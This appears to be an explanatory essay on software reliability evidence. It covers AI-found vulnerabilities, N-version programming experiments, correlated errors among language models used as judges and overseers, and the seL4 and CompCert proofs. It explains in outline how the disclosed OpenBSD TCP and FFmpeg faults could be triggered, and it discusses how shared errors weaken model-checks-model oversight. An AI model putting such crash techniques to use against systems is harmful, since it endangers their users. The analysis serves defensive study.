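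*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how many defects remained in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. The researchers work at Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview. They gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the resulting crashes on a five-level scale. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels combined and took complete control of the program's execution in ten fully patched projects. Each model had the same code and number of attempts, so the difference in results came from the models themselves.

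In their wider search for unknown faults, the researchers put each project in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies of the model then worked on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to check. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial findings. For memory errors, the researchers also had a nearly perfect check in Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses as a program runs.

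Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this search, which covers open-source projects in general, not only those in OSS-Fuzz. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the rest are in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
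| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The project counts include only projects that received reports. The search was wider and had covered more than 1,000 projects by May, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, and warns that these may include false alarms.

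#### How many of the findings are real

The 94% can't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed ones are probably better than average. A different Anthropic project shows how large this effect can be. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a model write tests for more than 100 popular Python packages, which produced 984 reports of ordinary faults. The researchers checked 50 of them and found that 56% were valid. Among the reports the model ranked highest, 86% were valid.

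The "confirmed" category also includes faults that someone had already reported and faults that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker can reach the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because many reported findings were duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones in the August records. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where five reported findings turned out to be one real vulnerability, one harmless bug and three false alarms.

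The model's severity ratings have been less reliable than its findings. Carlini and colleagues report that outside reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. But Garrity found that, among findings both the model and maintainers had rated by August, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. For example, the model rated one fault in Temporal, a system for running long computing jobs, as critical, but maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Outside reviewers can reproduce a fault from the code, but maintainers are more likely to know how people install and protect the program.

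Anthropic considers the number of patches more reliable than the number of confirmed findings, although it lags because patches take time. By that measure, the search had removed at least 629 faults in a year, from code that had often been in use for decades. The real number of new faults is probably several times higher, since reviewers had confirmed thousands and most reports were still waiting for a fix.

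### A fault that lasted 27 years

The oldest fault that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It dates from 1998, so it was probably present when Chou and colleagues ran four of their checkers on OpenBSD around 2001. Error rates were higher in OpenBSD than in Linux on all four checkers, but none of them looked for this kind of fault.

The fault is in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. The sender numbers each byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported selective acknowledgements, which let a receiver report that it has, say, bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD then keeps a list of the gaps, here just 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any filled gaps and, if necessary, adds a new one to the end of the list.

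Two mistakes combine to crash the machine:

1. The code checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible but doesn't check the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.
2. If one acknowledgement deletes the only gap and also adds a new one, the code tries to attach the new gap to a list entry that no longer exists. It writes to an invalid address, and the system crashes.

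The second mistake looks impossible to trigger, because no ordinary number satisfies both conditions it requires. The start of the acknowledged range would have to be at or below the start of the gap, so that the gap disappears, and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far, so that a new gap appears.

But TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only if they are less than about 2.1 billion apart, as genuine numbers always are. Because of the first mistake, an attacker can send a start value about 2.1 billion away from the real ones. Both subtractions then overflow and give the wrong sign, so the start passes as both below the gap and above the highest acknowledged byte. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over TCP could crash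 it this way repeatedly.

Finding this fault took about 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Another old fault, in the video library FFmpeg, survived years of heavy fuzzing for a similar reason. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and records the slice number for each part of the picture in a table of 16-bit entries, where 65,535 also means "no slice". Real frames contain a handful of slices, but a frame built with 65,536 of them makes the program treat an empty position as part of the picture and write outside its memory. Random changes to a video file are very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone who reads the code and notices that the slice count can exceed the 16-bit limit can construct one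 deliberately. As with Ariane 5, a number was too large for its 16-bit format, although here only an attacker would supply it.

### What carries over to learned systems

Ordinary TCP traffic never contains the acknowledgement that crashes OpenBSD. In Adams's terms, the fault's failure rate was practically zero, and another 27 years of normal operation would not have revealed it. Long use without incident is good evidence that a system rarely fails in that kind of use, but not that few faults remain, and it gives almost no protection once someone starts searching for them.

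Likewise, a year of serving many users without a serious failure doesn't show that few unusual requests would make a language model fail, or that an automated search would take long to find such a request.

Risk can also rise without any change to the system. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same known faults in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security notes that the test removed some of Firefox's other defenses, so these are not attacks on the complete browser. Still, a safety assessment that relied on the difficulty of writing such attacks would have become outdated when Mythos Preview appeared. An assessment of a learned system should therefore record how hard people and tools have searched for failures, and the developer should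 repeat the search when better tools appear.

Finding failures in a learned system is harder in one respect, because there is usually no equivalent of Address Sanitizer to confirm that a surprising output is a failure. Maaz and colleagues had this problem with ordinary software in their Python project. Their model flagged a function for calculating the date of Easter because it sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function used a different calendar. Only they could say what the correct behavior was, and for most requests to a language model, nobody has written down the correct behavior.

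These defect densities don't carry over to the behavior of AI models. The software that runs a model can contain ordinary faults, and Maaz and colleagues found a small one in Tokenizers, a library that splits text into pieces for language models. But the model's behavior comes from its learned numbers, or parameters, and there is no meaningful way to count faults in those. At one fault per thousand parameters, a model with 100 billion parameters would have 100 million faults, but that figure would not help predict how often it fails. A reviewer can judge whether a line of code does the job its programmer intended, but a single parameter usually has no job of its own. And while a program twice as long, written to the same standard, has about twice as many faults, larger models trained in similar ways generally make fewer mistakes.

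Adams's pattern could still hold for learned systems, with a few common kinds of failure and a great many rare ones. To test this, researchers would need a rule for deciding when two wrong answers come from the same fault. In a program, engineers can usually treat two failures as the same fault if one repair fixes both, but Anthropic still counted many of its findings twice. Retraining a model can change many answers at once, so this rule doesn't work for learned systems.

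## Controlled experiments: do separately built versions fail independently?

A program with hundreds of rare faults is less dangerous if something else catches its failures. Hardware engineers do this by installing three copies of a part and using the majority output, so the system fails only if at least two copies fail together. If each copy fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million.

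Butler and Finelli apply the formula to three programs that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If the failures are independent, the voted system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour, which counts as ultra-high reliability. If all three failed on exactly the same inputs, voting would not help, and the chance would be 0.36%, over 300,000 times higher.

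Engineers can make it plausible that parts that wear out will fail independently by giving them separate housings, power supplies and shielding. But copies of a program all contain the same faults, which is why Ariane 5's backup computer was no help. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, replaces the copies with N programs that separate teams write from the same specification.

The main advocate of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, thought that voting might produce highly reliable software at lower cost, even if the versions had skipped the usual verification. Someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red on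 any disagreement. These systems had a safe response to a failure, so they only needed to detect it. But like voting, they would have missed a failure in which both programs gave the same wrong output.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a circle of a given radius could contain certain points, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

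The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They used a specification that an earlier experiment had cleared of ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same fault from all of them.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference or crash as a failure. Twenty-three programs failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

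If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar formula gives the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracting both from one leaves the chance that two or more fail. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that, with the measured failure rates, this should happen on about 127 inputs in a million. It happened on 1,255. Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the result was 100 standard deviations too high, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence. At the same failure rates, three or more programs should fail together on less than one input. They did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

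A common education at one university can't explain this, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees.

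### The criticisms and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming and not N-version programming, which they described as a rigorous method. They also objected to the small programs and the 200-case acceptance test. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the critics' published definition. The 200 cases were an entry check, run after the students had tested their programs. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

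The critics also cited a later UCLA study, with six programs and 1,000 test inputs, which found few identical faults. But voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and the study counted faults. Programs with different faults can still fail together. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The best answer to the criticism is a replication by a NASA-led group, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, using 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group.

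Neither experiment used professional programmers or large programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. It is unclear whether programs written by professionals would fail together more or less often. Professionals make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes might be more alike. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

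### Eckhardt and Lee's model

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programmers can work independently and still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

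probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails, so the first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, meaning that each causes half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the rate under independence. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

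Three-way voting doesn't help in this example, because at least two of the three versions fail on half of the hard inputs, which is as often as a single version fails. Voting reduces failures when most programmers avoid a mistake and increases them when most programmers make it. If each hard input caused only 10% of versions to fail, voting would cut the failure rate on those inputs from 10% to 2.8%. If each caused 60% of versions to fail, voting would raise it from 60% to 65%.

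The formula assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions developed in different ways. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In principle, two such versions could fail together less often than independence predicts.

### What redundancy still buys

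In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. That is roughly an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, call the average benefit considerable. They also cite aircraft flight controls and railway signals that use diverse software and have proved very reliable over long use.

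It is hard to know how much a particular system benefits from having multiple versions. Multiplying the versions' failure rates usually underestimates how often they fail together, and often by a lot. Burns and Littlewood consider measuring how dependent the failures are about as hard as testing the whole system as a black box, so they prefer to pair a complex program with a backup simple enough that it might be perfect. It is also unclear whether a second version is worth the effort. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, that had compared N-version programming with putting the effort into other techniques.

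Even if an experiment found that unreliable programs fail independently, this would not establish independence at ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, a three-version system fails about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing then has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Ruling out such an error takes as long as testing the complete system.

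### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models in five coding tools and requested programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the expected joint failures come from one very unreliable program. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

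Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether a circle of a given radius can contain three points, they used the circle that passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle is enough.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The other groups failed on an average of 416 inputs, nearly all of the 429 on which at least two programs failed together. Voting therefore corrected the mistakes that only one program made, including most of those in the worst program, but had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared.

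Language models that answer questions directly also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

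Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. This excess agreement grew with capability, even between models from different developers. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that good models get wrong explains little of the trend.

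Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters.

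#### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Developers often use several language models as judges and treat agreement as evidence that a judgment is correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. They used the average correlation between the judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges each panel was equivalent to, applying the same correction that Kaur applied to related prompts.

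| Panel | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models more than doubled the number of independent opinions, because strong and weak models share few errors. But the larger panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone.

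Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine independent judges of that accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

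Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that all give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the key's labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among the open-weight judges. But the strongest judges disagree with the key only about 8% of the time, so a few wrong labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and the people disagreed with one another on many of those items.

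### Using one model to check another

Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, and a developer sends every disagreement to a person. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among the three strongest judges, both are wrong on about 4.8%. The second judge then exposes about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. The second judge is still useful, but both judges agree on the remaining errors, so those are not sent to a person.

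Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

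Choosing a checker from another company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between strong judges from different companies as between Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second-stage checker improved accuracy by 10 percentage points where its errors were least like those of the judge it replaced, and by 3 points where they were most alike. Using a checker from a different model family made no clear difference. The experiment had only six arrangements, but its result fits Littlewood and Miller's extension of the model, in which the benefit of using two methods depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both.

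A developer can test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

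Planted errors also give a developer known failures for estimating a checker's detection rate when real failures are rare. But they may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes, particularly mistakes the checker would have made too. The natural errors in these studies occurred on several percent of items or more. For failures that occur once in a million answers, assuming that the checker fails independently would be the kind of extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned against.

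## Case histories: what was proved about seL4 and CompCert

Testing and redundancy give weak evidence about failures too rare to observe. A proof can cover those failures, and the proofs about the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert show how.

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel. It switches between programs, controls their memory and passes messages between them, but leaves files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the version they proved correct. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux.

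### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one above it. The table shows how each describes the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running program or part of one) gets the processor next.

| Level | Length | How it describes the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines in the language of the proof checker | Choose any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
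| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Search the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first ready thread |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, with pointers and tightly packed data |
| Binary | One file of numbers | The processor instructions that the compiler produced from the C code |

A lower level refines an upper one if every behavior of the lower level is also a behavior of the upper one:

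behaviors of the C code ⊆ behaviors of the abstract specification

A behavior here is a record of everything that user programs can observe as the system runs. Suppose threads P and Q are ready, P has the higher priority, and thread R is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run P, Q or the idle thread. The C code always runs P, which is acceptable because it only narrows the choice. If a mistake made the C code run R, the proof would fail because the specification does not allow that behavior.

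A specification this loose would also allow a kernel that always ran the idle thread. The executable specification excludes that because it fixes the order of the search. Refinement is transitive, so if the binary refines the C code and the C code refines the specifications, the binary also refines the specifications.

A kernel can run indefinitely and receive any sequence of requests, so nobody can check its behaviors one at a time. The engineers instead used forward simulation, a method based on single steps. They defined a relation R that holds when a state of the C program and a state of the specification represent the same situation, for example when a linked list in the C program contains exactly the threads in the specification's set. They proved that whenever R holds and the C program takes a step, the specification can take a step after which R holds again. So if R holds when the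 kernel starts, it holds after any number of steps. The kernel has a limited number of kinds of step, mainly its system calls (the requests that programs make to it), and the proof for each kind covers every possible starting state.

### A toy invariant

Many steps are safe only in states that the kernel can reach. The proof therefore needs invariants, which are properties that hold in every reachable state. About 80% of the properties Klein and colleagues proved concern preserving invariants.

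Consider a toy kernel that keeps a list of threads that are ready to run. Each thread has a flag to show whether it is on the list, so that the kernel doesn't have to search. There are two operations:

- **add(t)**: if t's flag is off, put t at the end of the list and turn the flag on.
- **remove(t)**: if t's flag is on, take one copy of t off the list and turn the flag off.

The engineers want to prove that no thread is ever on the list twice, because "remove" would then leave a copy behind. The list starts empty, so the property holds at first. But the proof that "add" preserves it fails. If t is on the list once and its flag is off, "add" puts it there a second time. The toy kernel never reaches such a state, but the engineers can't rely on that until they have proved it.

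They solve this by proving the stronger property that a thread's flag is on if the thread appears on the list exactly once, and off if the thread doesn't appear at all.

1. At the start, the list is empty and every flag is off, so the invariant holds.
2. If "add" finds the flag on, it changes nothing. If it finds the flag off, t is not on the list, so afterwards t appears once and its flag is on.
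3. If "remove" finds the flag off, it changes nothing. If it finds the flag on, t appears exactly once, so afterwards t is gone and its flag is off.

Neither operation affects other threads, so the invariant holds in every reachable state, and no thread is ever on the list twice.

Suppose a programmer adds an operation that deletes a thread and frees its memory, but forgets to take the thread off the list. The list can then contain a thread that no longer exists, and the kernel may crash when it tries to run that thread. The proof fails at the new operation, even if no tester ever deleted a thread that was on the list.

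seL4 has more than 150 invariants, and every operation has to preserve all of them. Some are simple, such as that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Others connect distant parts of the kernel. For example, if any program holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

### What the correctness proof excludes

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never uses an invalid memory address, and finishes every system call. This is true whatever programs run on it, because user programs in the model can behave in any way, including maliciously. The specification uses 32-bit numbers instead of unbounded whole numbers, so the proof has to cover values that wrap around, like those that let an attacker crash OpenBSD.

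The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already uncovered another 16 before the proof of that code began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge the cynical objection that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts. This makes mistakes less likely but still possible, so the team went on to prove that the specification has specific properties users want.

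### Integrity and confidentiality

The security proofs that followed start from an access policy, which divides a system into components and lists what each may do to the others (Klein 2014). In an example from *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, component A may send messages to component B but has no other rights over it.

Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy allows. Whatever code A runs and system calls it makes, it can affect only itself, B's message buffer, and whether B is waiting or running. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that A can never acquire more rights than the policy gives it. This theorem requires a sensible policy in which, for example, a component it is meant to confine cannot pass its access rights to another component.

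Confidentiality means that a component can't learn what the policy forbids it to know. This is harder to state, because reading data doesn't change it. The definition therefore compares two runs of the system. The runs start from states that look identical to B but differ elsewhere, for instance in a password that A stores. If the policy lets the currently running component send information to B, the states must look identical to that component too. The kernel then takes one step from each state. If the resulting states always look identical to B, B has learned nothing about the password.

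Refinement preserves integrity but does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to choose either 0 or 1 for a variable that B can see. A program that sets the variable to a bit of A's password satisfies the specification, but it leaks the password one bit at a time. The team therefore had to write a version of the specification that leaves no such visible choices open.

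The proof also required changing the kernel. The original scheduler chose the next thread by priority, so one component's activity could affect when another ran. The new scheduler gave each component fixed periods of time. Among the theorem's other conditions, the kernel must disable all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to check regularly whether their devices need attention.

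The team had already proved that the C code refines the specification, so they could prove these theorems about the specification and apply them to the code. Klein told Muehlhauser in an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proving integrity this way took a twentieth of the effort of the original code proof.

### CompCert: what it means to compile correctly

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates it. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is that the compiled program should behave as the source program's meaning prescribes.

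CompCert's theorem makes this precise. According to Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a program's observable behavior consists of its inputs and outputs, in order, and how it ends. It can finish, run forever, or go wrong by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Writing S ⇓ B for "program S has behavior B", the theorem covers every source program S, compiled program C and behavior B other than going wrong:

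if CompCert compiles S to C, and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

Leroy allowed the compiled program to behave differently from the source program in some cases, because requiring identical behavior would forbid useful optimizations. For example, a compiler may remove a division by zero whose result is never used, and the compiled program then runs normally where the source program would go wrong. For source programs that don't go wrong, the theorem amounts to refinement. CompCert's version of C and its model of the processor both give each program exactly one behavior for given inputs, so the compiled program can't have any extra behaviors.

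CompCert may also fail to compile a program. A compiler that failed on every program would satisfy the theorem, so people still have to test whether CompCert compiles the programs they need.

The 2009 version translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each with a formally defined meaning. If every pass preserves behavior, the whole chain does, so Leroy could prove the passes separately. Consider this two-line program, which receives a number a:

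```
x = a + 1;
return x * 2;
```

The table shows a simplified version of it at four points in the chain.

| Stage | The program |
|---|---|
| Source | x = a + 1; return x * 2 |
| After conversion to single steps | x ← a + 1; y ← x × 2; return y |
| After register allocation | r ← r + 1; r ← r × 2; return r |
| Assembly code | Three processor instructions: add, multiply, return |

### How a simulation argument proves one pass

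Register allocation assigns each variable a storage location. The intermediate language allows any number of variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, its fastest storage locations, so variables have to share them. In the example, a, x and y all use register r.

To prove that this pass preserves behavior, Leroy needed a relation between states of the program before and after it, as in the seL4 proof. He required a variable to have the same value as its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still read it. Requiring this of every variable would fail after the first line. If a is 5, then x and the register are both 6 after that line, while a is still 5 in the original program. The mismatch is harmless because the program never reads a again.

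| Point in the program | Values before the pass | Live variable | Register r after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a = 5 | a | 5 |
| After the first line | a = 5, x = 6 | x | 6 |
| Before returning | a = 5, x = 6, y = 12 | y | 12 |

This table shows only one input, but the same steps work for any value of a. If r equals a at the start, then r equals x after both programs add 1, and r equals y after both double the result. The two programs therefore return the same number. The full proof repeats this reasoning for each kind of instruction in the language, so it covers every program the compiler accepts.

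The relation also shows when two variables cannot safely share a register. If the second line were "return x * a", a would still be live after the first line. With both variables in r, the compiled program would return 6 × 6 = 36 instead of 6 × 5 = 30.

CompCert prevents this even though the code that chooses the registers is unverified. Good methods for making that choice are hard to prove correct, so Leroy wrote a small checker and proved that correct instead. The checker looks for conflicting variables that share a register, and CompCert stops if the checker finds any. A fault in the unverified code can therefore make compilation fail, but it can't produce a wrong program.

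### Two proofs that did not fit together

The seL4 team tried compiling their kernel with CompCert. At first the kernel crashed, because the scripts that combined its parts into one file relied on how GCC, a widely used compiler, behaves. They fixed that easily. But the kernel also sometimes converts integers into memory addresses, which the C standard leaves undefined. The seL4 team's model of C allows these conversions, but as Klein understood it, CompCert's does not. CompCert translated the code as expected, but its theorem didn't apply, because by CompCert's definition the kernel was a program that "goes wrong".

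The team therefore checked GCC's output directly. One tool converts each function in the binary into a logical formula, using a model of the Arm processor that its developers had compared with real hardware. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the formula refines the corresponding C function. At GCC's first optimization level, this had worked by 2014 for every function covered by the original C proof, except those that control the hardware directly. At the second level, it had worked for 214 of 266 functions. Users of a binary that passes no longer have to trust GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

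Both projects had proofs about C, but they defined C slightly differently, which prevented the team from combining the proofs. Anyone who builds a system from verified parts has to check that each part's guarantees match the next part's assumptions.

### What the theorems assume and leave out

The table compares the two trusted bases. The entries for seL4 mostly come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

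| Assumption | seL4 | CompCert in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor matches its model, and devices that access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel | The processor matches the model of PowerPC assembly code |
| Unverified code | About 340 lines of Arm assembly code, including cache management, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel | The parser that reads C files, the assembler and the linker |
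| Meaning of C | The model of C is right, unless someone has checked the binary | The model of C is right |
| Proof tools | The proof checker Isabelle/HOL, plus other tools for the binary | The proof checker Coq, and the tools that turn its output into a working compiler |
| Correct use | Access rights match the policy | The source program never does anything undefined |

Proof checkers are probably the least worrying of the things these proofs depend on. They rely on a small core that checks every step, and both teams consider errors there much less likely than errors elsewhere. The seL4 team has found small defects in its unverified code and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers.

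CompCert's theorem rules out faults that the verified passes might introduce, such as an optimization that removes a necessary calculation. It does not cover faults already in the source program, so CompCert will translate a wrong formula as written. It also doesn't cover running time, so a compiled program could satisfy the theorem and still reveal a password through the time it takes to check a guess.

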